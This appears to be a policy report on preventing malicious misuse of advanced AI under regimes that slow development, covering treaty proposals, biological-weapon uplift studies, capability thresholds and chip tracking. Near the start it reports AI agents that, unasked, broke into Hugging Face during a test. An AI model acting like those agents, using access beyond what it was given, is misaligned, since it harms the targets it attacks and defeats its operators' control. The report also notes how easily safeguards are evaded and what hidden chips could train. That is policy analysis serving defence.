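# Preventing malicious misuse of advanced AI when its development is slowed or controlled

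## What controlled development means and which misuse it must prevent

A controlled-development regime is any treaty, law or company policy that deliberately limits who may develop advanced AI or how fast. Several detailed proposals for one appeared in 2025 and 2026, some from research institutes and some from the heads of leading AI companies. Most are meant mainly to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm and the system does what its user wants.

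In summer 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and he treats the event as a failure of control. If a criminal gang had sent the same agents against the same servers, it would have been misuse. Training agents to follow instructions more faithfully would help prevent failures like the one at Hugging Face, but it would do nothing against the gang, because the gang wants agents that obey it.

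### How developers make a model, and who can run it

Developers train a model by running an automated process that repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers score well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

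Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (four million billion billion). The largest training runs need thousands of specialised, expensive chips, so most plans for controlling AI start with the chips.

Running a trained model, called inference, needs far less hardware at any one time than training it, and copying the weights costs almost nothing. The expense of training therefore keeps a capability out of most people's reach only until someone trains a model that has it. After that, who can use the capability depends on who can access the model.

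Users of a hosted model send their requests to the provider's servers and have no access to the weights, so the provider can refuse a request, log it or cut the user off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and use the model without going through a provider. They can also remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank CFG, says that such models "cannot be contained" once public, but it still favours releasing many of them, in tiers according to their demonstrated safety.

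### Four kinds of regime

The strictest kind of controlled development is a halt by treaty. The most worked-out example is the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computing, along with research that would make dangerous models cheaper to train. The halt could last for decades. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which Scher and colleagues expect to escape human control if anyone builds it with present methods. They list misuse among the risks, but they think humanity could probably survive even a catastrophe caused by misuse, whereas a takeover by AI would be permanent. They treat less misuse as a further benefit of the halt, and as a reason for people who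 do not fear a takeover to support it. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and proliferation among the conditions for lifting the restrictions. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for a permanent national ban on superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

In a supervised slowdown, AI development continues under joint control. The model case is Plan A, which a group of forecasters published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, is the fullest short account. The two governments take joint control of the supply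 of new AI chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. They then together raise a shared limit on AI capability, and pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the most gifted humans. The plan aims to prevent human extinction and permanent rule by whoever owns the AI.

Misuse matters more in Plan A than its headline aims suggest, because everyone in the world would have access to the resulting systems. The blog concedes that someone could use the technology that cures cancer to make biological weapons. The scenario therefore confines AI-assisted industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor heavily. This would catch a weapons programme that needs a factory, but it is less clear how it would stop a small group working from a rented laboratory outside the zones. Stopping such a group would depend mainly on controlling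 what the AI systems will help with.

Denial is the approach of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and theirs is the one plan of the four that gives malicious outsiders a full pillar of their own. Between great powers they rely on deterrence. A state that made a bid for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They name this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and hold that it already roughly describes the world. Against "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose non-proliferation with three levers:

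- governments keep track of high-end AI chips and stop smuggling;
- developers and states protect the weights of the most advanced models;
- AI companies detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

The sabotage half of the strategy suits large data centres, which are good targets. A copy of a model on a terrorist's own computer is hard to target, so the only half that helps there is denying terrorists access to the model.

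Pacing, the mildest kind, comes from the companies. In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because of the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. It rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would require government agencies or licensed testers to examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing, but gives no values for them.

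On the day that essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published its *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. To measure capability, they favour using perplexity alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains perplexity as a gauge of how well a language model predicts text.

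The OpenAI proposal mentions misuse by third parties in only one clause, which asks that the standards minimise opportunities for it. A model would pass the first threshold if people could still monitor it. Perplexity is a general measure, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they know about pathogens. Amodei discusses misuse at greater length, arguing that whether anyone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports and outside testing but doubts that either could be enforced effectively, since a company could game a risk report fairly easily.

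### Who would misuse AI, and for what

Malicious actors differ in skill, money and aim, and a safeguard that stops one class may not trouble another.

| Actor | Skill and money | Usual aim | What an AI system could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Little money; skill varies widely | Revenge, ideology, notoriety | Expert guidance they could not get elsewhere |
| Criminal groups | Some money; good skills in a narrow trade | Profit | Speed, and more victims per member |
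| Terrorist groups | Some money; few specialists | Mass harm or coercion for a cause | Skills they cannot recruit |
| States | Large budgets and professional staff | Military advantage, espionage, control of a population | Faster weapons work, cheap surveillance |
| Insiders | Working access to weights, code or safeguards | Money, ideology or personal power; sometimes under threat | Use of systems that no outsider can reach |

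The last column describes uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they had before. In biology, uplift matters most for people who want to do great harm but lack the training. A state with its own weapons laboratories gains less from a chatbot's advice, but it is by far the most capable of stealing a model. An actor's aims also matter, because the threat of retaliation can restrain a government or a gang with something to lose but has little effect on someone who is ready to die in the attack.

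Three harms recur in all these proposals. Biological weapons come first in most accounts because an attack may be much cheaper than the defence against it, and Scher and colleagues suggest that attackers may keep the advantage permanently. They are more hopeful about cyberattacks in the long run, because defenders may eventually harden all critical infrastructure. However, AI systems able to attack that infrastructure will probably arrive before the work is complete, leaving a dangerous period in between.

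The third harm is repression or the seizure of power, through mass surveillance, propaganda and automated policing. The likely culprits are governments and companies that hold the technology lawfully. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control an obedient superintelligence. They also admit that their remedy, which uses central data centres and tracks researchers, creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think an unrestrained race would create more.

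### Why slowing development does not by itself stop misuse

A slower pace helps because fewer new dangerous abilities appear each year and defenders have longer to prepare for those that do. But all four kinds of regime leave existing models in use. One of the stated merits of MIRI's draft is that it keeps today's applications available, which assumes that today's models are safe enough to leave running. That assumption is harder to hold now than when the draft appeared. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the models of 2023 were incapable of significant cyberattacks and that the picture had since become "totally different". A halt that began in December 2026 would leave in place whatever danger the current models carry.

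MIRI's scheme works by controlling training, and MIRI argues that governments must act before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause catastrophe just by being run, the rules must also cover inference, which MIRI acknowledges takes more invasive measures. MIRI says the same is true of a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the restrictions on hardware.

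The draft's details show why inference is harder to police. Inspectors would first determine whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an existing one, which is generally allowed. They would not inspect small groups of chips, because the draft allows up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Both rules are sensible if running a model is harmless. If it is not, inspectors must know which model is running, who is using it and what they are asking for, and the unmonitored chips become a serious gap. Controlling inference also affects the daily work of everyone who uses AI, not just the limited number of developers and data centres affected by controls on training.

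Slowing only the leading companies also shrinks their lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI on Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. During that lead, the makers of the best models can offer them to defenders first. If the followers do not slow down too, defenders have less time before models with weaker safeguards or public weights reach the same level. Rules that bind the followers equally avoid this, which is one argument for a treaty over voluntary restraint.

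### Five routes to a dangerous capability

Someone who wants to do harm with AI can get the capability they need in five ways. Blocking one achieves little if another stays open to the same person. For example, strict filters on a hosted model will not stop an attacker who can download an equally capable one.

The easiest way to misuse advanced AI is to use a hosted model under false pretences. The attacker opens an account, then disguises the purpose of the requests or looks for wording that gets past the safeguards. Scher and colleagues still called getting past them relatively easy in late 2025. A lone individual can do this, but it also gives the provider the most power to respond, since every request passes through its servers.

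Theft of the weights removes that power. The thief can run the model privately, remove its refusals and share copies. States are the most dangerous thieves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. If that is right, a regime that relies on company security alone leaves the weights exposed to the best-equipped attackers.

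With an open-weight model, an attacker has the same freedom without having to break in. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can log their use or withdraw them, so the decision to publish is the last chance to withhold the capability.

Attackers can also train their own model. They need chips, data and skilled people, and they benefit from algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train a model better or more cheaply. At the frontier, this is a route for states and very rich organisations. Plan A expects 98.5 per cent of existing chips to be located and assumes that a cheating government would use the rest for a project hidden from the other side's inspectors. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lowers the cost and lets attackers with access to a hosted model make one of their own. Amodei therefore wants measures against unauthorised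 distillation as well as limits on chip exports, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Finally, employees, contractors and executives who already have access can copy the weights for someone else, leak algorithmic secrets or switch off a safeguard. These insiders can also misuse a powerful unreleased model on the company's own machines, which defences against theft would not detect because nothing is stolen. Hendrycks et al. class insider threats among the problems that have no purely technical solution, because every added check on trusted staff also slows their legitimate work. The threat is hardest to prevent when it comes from the company's leaders, who may have the authority to change the checks.

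## Deciding which capabilities are too dangerous to release freely

Most of what an advanced model can do is harmless, and a regime that locked all of it away would lose the benefits for little gain in safety. Regulators and developers therefore need capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model must have stricter safeguards. To set one, they have to:

1. name a harmful task;
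2. find out what now stops people from completing it;
3. measure how much of that obstacle the model removes;
4. convert the result into expected harm;
5. decide how much expected harm justifies restrictions.

Finding that a model has dangerous knowledge means little until evaluators have worked out what attackers lack. If attackers lack practical skill, a model that can explain why an experiment failed may help them a lot, while one that can only recite a textbook adds almost nothing.

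### The obstacles to a biological attack

Righetti (2025), who works at the research institute GovAI, goes through these steps for one narrow case in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In this case, a "lone wolf" makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The term "lone wolf" here means one to five people with no state or terrorist organisation directing them. Righetti chose lone wolves because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could change their chances the most. The calculation excludes states, large groups and other weapons such as anthrax, so the total biological risk must be higher than these figures.

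An attacker has to identify a virus that would spread among people, obtain materials and work for months without detection, and master laboratory techniques that scientists usually learn in person from a mentor. Righetti rates the choice of virus and the laboratory work as hard, and the practical arrangements as moderately difficult. The experts he interviewed did not think that any one of these obstacles stops every attempt, or that removing one would guarantee success.

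For each obstacle Righetti describes a test result that would show AI had lowered it:

- **Laboratory work:** in a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 people with a science or engineering degree to produce an influenza virus within three months.
- **Planning:** judges chosen by the national security community give attack plans written with AI an average of 7 out of 9.
- **Choice of virus:** most of a similar panel thinks that a design by an expert team is likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.

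The planning scale comes from a RAND exercise in which teams with only internet access scored 3.5. In January 2024, RAND reported that the models of the time had made no significant difference to such plans, but that result is now only of historical interest.

### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti's model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the share who could make the virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20 per cent. D is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million.

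The first four numbers differ by education. The arrows in the table show how Righetti changes them for a future AI without safeguards that passes both the laboratory and the planning test.

| Group | People (A) | Laboratory success (L) | Practical success (O) | Attempts per million people a year (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
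| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti ran the calculation many times, drawing each input from its plausible range. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the value American agencies place on a life, the extra 12,000 deaths equal about $100 billion a year. If AI also helps to find a more dangerous virus, the figure reaches 52,000 deaths.

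The death figures are medians, and a small chance of a very large epidemic pulls the average well above the median. Simply multiplying the central probability by 2.5 million deaths gives nearly 4,000 a year today and about 26,000 with the AI. These larger numbers are better for comparing expected harm with the cost of a safeguard.

Motivation affects the result more than the laboratory tests might suggest. Biology PhDs are few, but Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely as other graduates to try, and on the table's figures they account for about three-quarters of today's risk. With the AI, the other graduates account for about three-fifths of the risk. Part of the increase comes from assuming that people without a PhD become twice as likely to try once success looks easier, which no laboratory test can check. If their motivation stays the same, the table's figures give a fourfold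 increase in risk instead of sevenfold.

Changing one input at a time has a limited effect. If only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 per cent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rises to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, they exceed 100,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many PhDs would want to do this and how bad the worst epidemics could be. Better tests of AI models would not reduce either uncertainty. Passing the planning test does not change any number in the O column, because Righetti had already assumed that anyone able to make a virus is unusually capable and treats the two adjustments as cancelling out.

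How long people persist also affects what a model must do to be dangerous. Righetti estimates that of the people who would put a month into such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. Yet most of the graduates who could succeed today would need at least a year. To raise the risk much, an AI has to make success possible for the larger number who would give up after three to six months.

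Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These results are weaker support than they seem, because all eleven people had read Righetti's draft first. Their answers also varied so much that some people's ranges did not overlap. The calculation is better suited to showing which assumption a disagreement depends on than to supplying a figure for a law.

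### What happened when novices tried

Laboratory success is the number in the model that AI developers can measure most directly. To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. In 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model this way with ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, too few people for a clear answer.

The first large laboratory trial took place in summer 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless one. Of these participants, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude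 Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added partway through. The developers' misuse classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, were off.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. This is far from the gain of ten percentage points in Righetti's laboratory test, though the trial was shorter than the three months in his test, used a different virus and involved mostly undergraduates.

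AI may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

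One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If that fully explained the result, better chatbots would change little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' conversations and notebooks. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which did the analysis with RAND.

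In one study, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the handwork was the main barrier. A reanalysis found that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the final assembly with the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate of the handwork could be as high as 41 per cent. Some of the failures came from bad advice from the AI. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

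This weakens the trial as evidence about current models. It does not show how large an effect a new trial would find, because the 29 may have been more able participants who would have done better at the handwork anyway. The trial's participants had nothing newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and models have kept improving at the kind of help the novices lacked. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, built around everyday problems such as ambiguous images and failed experiments. It reported improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

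*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI already helped novices substantially with work done on a computer. Novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks either with AI or with the internet alone. Average accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether people know how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it. This trial and the laboratory one both appeared in February 2026, but read separately they give very different impressions of the danger.

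### Why benchmarks, trials and experts disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and it is cheap enough to run on every new model before release. But experts write the questions in precise technical language, and the model answers them without a human user. A novice using the model may not know what to ask or may accept a wrong answer.

Novices using AI scored about half as high on the virology test as recent models working alone. The models scored 55 to 61 per cent, while leading experts averaged 22 per cent on parts of the test, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, Righetti recalls that o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties. o3 was one of the models available to the people at Active Site.

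Human trials include those losses, so they better reflect how much AI would help a real attacker, but they can still overestimate or underestimate that help. The participants at Active Site did not have to buy equipment, hide their work or get past a misuse classifier, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. However, they could use the AI only during the sessions and had only four hours of training with it. An attacker with a year and a newer model would have advantages that the trial did not measure.

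Expert judgement can cover what the tests leave out, including motive, secrecy and what happens after a release, but it is the least consistent evidence. In a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters that Righetti drew on, estimates of novices' chances in the laboratory differed by several orders of magnitude. The Active Site trial offered a rare chance to check such judgements. Experts and forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. They overestimated the novices in both groups, and greatly overestimated how much the AI would help.

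The argument about tacit knowledge is still unsettled. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience protects the public less than many people assume. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. If they are right, a trial built around a demanding procedure may be testing the wrong task. SecureBio also developed the virology test and took part in the reanalysis of the trial, so these three pieces of evidence are less independent than they appear.

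A regulator can still use benchmarks, trials and expert judgment for different purposes. If a model does badly on a benchmark even after testers have tried hard to draw out its full ability, it probably cannot coach a novice, and there is little reason to pay for a trial. A high score is a reason to run one. The regulator needs experts to estimate what nobody can test ethically, such as how many people would attempt misuse.

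### Thresholds now in use

The American government has decided to set the threshold for cyberattack capabilities itself. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), orders the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, among others, to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives August 1, 2026 as the deadline for that definition. Once a model qualifies, its developer falls under a voluntary framework that includes provisions on early access for trusted partners.

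The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Developers may discuss with the government whether a model is covered, but officials will share the test results with them only "as appropriate". Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warns that classification gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

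Some of this secrecy makes sense, because attackers could use a published test to work out which models are worth stealing, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But outsiders cannot check whether a secret threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to every company. One remedy would be to publish the kinds of task tested and the reasoning behind the threshold while keeping the test questions secret. The order's test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly in biology could fall below the threshold.

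In biology, the companies set their own thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Righetti quotes, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti concludes that an AI that passed both the laboratory test and the planning test would meet this definition.

Whether a risk meets the definition depends on whether one counts the size of the event or the expected deaths, because the definition specifies an amount of harm but no probability. Any epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, so today's risk of 0.15 per cent a year already qualifies if only the size of the event matters. If expected deaths are used instead, today's 2,000 is a borderline case and 14,000 is well over the threshold. A usable threshold has to include a probability as well as an amount of damage,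 and specify whether it covers the total risk or only the part that AI adds.

Companies have acted before anyone could show that a threshold had been crossed. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. It also means that two companies with the same written threshold can behave differently if one demands stronger evidence. Limits on computing, measured in FLOP, avoid this problem because they are easier to check, but they do not measure whether a model can help anyone make a weapon.

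### Which mistake is worse

If the threshold for restricting a capability is too low, people with good reasons to use a model lose a useful tool. A virologist working on a vaccine may ask much the same questions as someone planning a biological attack, and a company testing its own network needs the same skills as someone breaking into it. The loss is hard to see because nobody can identify the treatments that restrictions delayed. But the people affected can at least complain, and the developer can relax the restriction.

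If the threshold is too high, the developer may find out only after release, from a later trial or an attack. The developer can correct that mistake on a hosted model but not on an open-weight one. The two kinds of release therefore need different thresholds, and the same test result can justify releasing a model on the developer's servers while withholding its weights.

Delays in getting trial results make it more likely that a threshold will be too high in practice. The sessions at Active Site ended in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of the models' bad advice followed in November. If regulators wait for a trial to prove uplift before restricting a model, its developer will already have replaced it. It is safer to apply safeguards when a model does well on benchmarks, and then lift them if a trial with that model finds little effect. The trial needs a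 deadline, because otherwise a temporary restriction can become permanent without anyone checking whether it was necessary. A regime that slows releases could require the trial before release, which is one of the more practical uses of the extra time.

How cautious to be also depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Righetti argues that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would call for action, but also for comparison with other dangers such as natural pandemics, and he favours targeted safeguards over broad restrictions. He compares them to seatbelts, which made driving safer without a ban on cars. If crossing the threshold only triggers a filter that blocks a narrow set of requests, and qualified researchers can apply for an exemption, a false alarm does little harm and the threshold can be low. If the whole model must be withdrawn, regulators will need much stronger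 evidence before they act.

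## Stopping outsiders from training their own dangerous models

Restricting who may use a model does not stop someone who can train an equally capable one. Controls on training rely mainly on controlling chips, because advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, while data and ideas are easy to copy. Governments have to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, gather them in monitored sites, verify how they are used, and deny them to states and groups outside the agreement.

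### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the amount of computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They would prefer to limit what a model can do.

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
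| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than 4 years |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Ban | More than 145 days |

For a run in the middle band, the developer must submit all the code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts. Officials can also pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities, so tests for dangerous biology or hacking skills would fit here.

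The upper limit on training compute is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The draft does not try to withdraw those models whose weights are public, and only limits how much more training anyone may give them.

The last column shows what someone could do with the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use half of that capacity. The speed of 16 chips is then:

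16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about four years, and one of 10²² FLOP takes about 15 days. Scher and colleagues give "around one week" for the smaller run, which is consistent with chips working twice as fast by using less precise arithmetic. The larger run would then take about two years. Whether it took two years or four, the owner of 16 chips would probably finish with a model that was long out of date.

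A buyer who ignores the 16-chip rule can train a model much faster. At 2025 prices, 160 H100s cost about $5 million, and they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five months.

### Why the limits weaken with time

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take one twenty-seventh as much, and the 16 chips could train it in about 54 days instead of four years. After a little over four years, it would take less than 10²² FLOP, and the draft would allow anyone to train it without telling the authorities.

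Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but they would soon have to monitor very small numbers of chips. To give the same protection after three years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one. If the trend has continued, a government that adopted the draft's original numbers in December 2026 would get a limit about three times looser in practice than the one MIRI proposed a year earlier. Chip prices are also falling, by 30 per cent a year for the same computing power according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Together the two trends would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability more than fourfold a year.

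This is the reason for MIRI's ban on research into training that takes less computing. The threefold figure is an average, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials can see steady progress coming and tighten the limits, but a jump might give them no warning.

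Research is harder to police than chips because there is much less to count. MIRI proposes relying on interviews, whistleblowers and the small number of people with the necessary skills, which it estimates at thousands or tens of thousands. That number is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because AI systems now do part of the research.

### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. They must submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until officials have supervised its destruction, so that nobody can write off a chip and keep using it. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of small clusters may have to move them to a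 monitored site and use them remotely.

Inspectors can check a chip's location in person, or the chip can report it through a built-in security mechanism. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that physical inspections could start immediately, though they require access to the data centres. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough to use between rival states, so they propose starting with inspectors.

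Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are easy to find because they have a visible footprint and draw a great deal of power. Plan A's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips depends on this. Astral Codex Ten explains that most AI chips sit in giant data centres, and that investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The estimate is a forecast of what competent governments could achieve, and nobody has yet attempted such a search.

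Evidence on smuggling suggests that the last few per cent of AI computing would be hard to account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China in breach of American export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing and 3 per cent of the world's, which is twice the share that Plan A expects to miss.

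Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or left legal channels. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. The two methods share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

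Customer records are not enough, because in the biggest cases investigators relying on the seller's records would have looked in the wrong place. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. In another case, Nvidia counted about 86,000 processors at the sites of a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000.

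Smuggled chips might still be found, since under Plan A China would be a party to the agreement and its government could search its own companies. The world's stock of chips will also be much larger by the late 2020s, when Plan A would begin, so chips smuggled before 2026 will make up a smaller share of it. But a government that meant to cheat would have little reason to report chips that the other side could not trace.

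New chips should be easier to track because so few factories can make them. But CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. Factory inspectors therefore have to find out who is behind each order as well as count the chips.

### What the missing 1.5 per cent could do

Plan A's forecasters calculate that a government which hid 1.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so that share would be about 330,000.

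That estimate is less reassuring about misuse, because a model can help with a serious attack long before it can give anyone control of the world. In principle, 330,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's upper limit, in under two hours. A covert project would have to spread the chips over several sites to avoid detection, which would slow it down. But even 3,300 chips could pass the limit in about a week.

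How much this matters depends on who has the chips:

- **A large state's covert project** would have the staff and data to use them well. The main gain might be faster cyberattacks, or a model without safeguards that it could pass to allied groups.
- **A smaller state** could gain more, because a capable model might replace specialists it does not have. A few thousand chips would be enough to train one if it could find people who know how.
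- **A criminal buyer** could probably get hundreds. One black-market seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 weeks. They would cost over $9 million at ordinary prices, however, and the buyer would still need skilled staff. Most criminals would find it easier to download an open-weight model.

### Checking what chips do without exposing secrets

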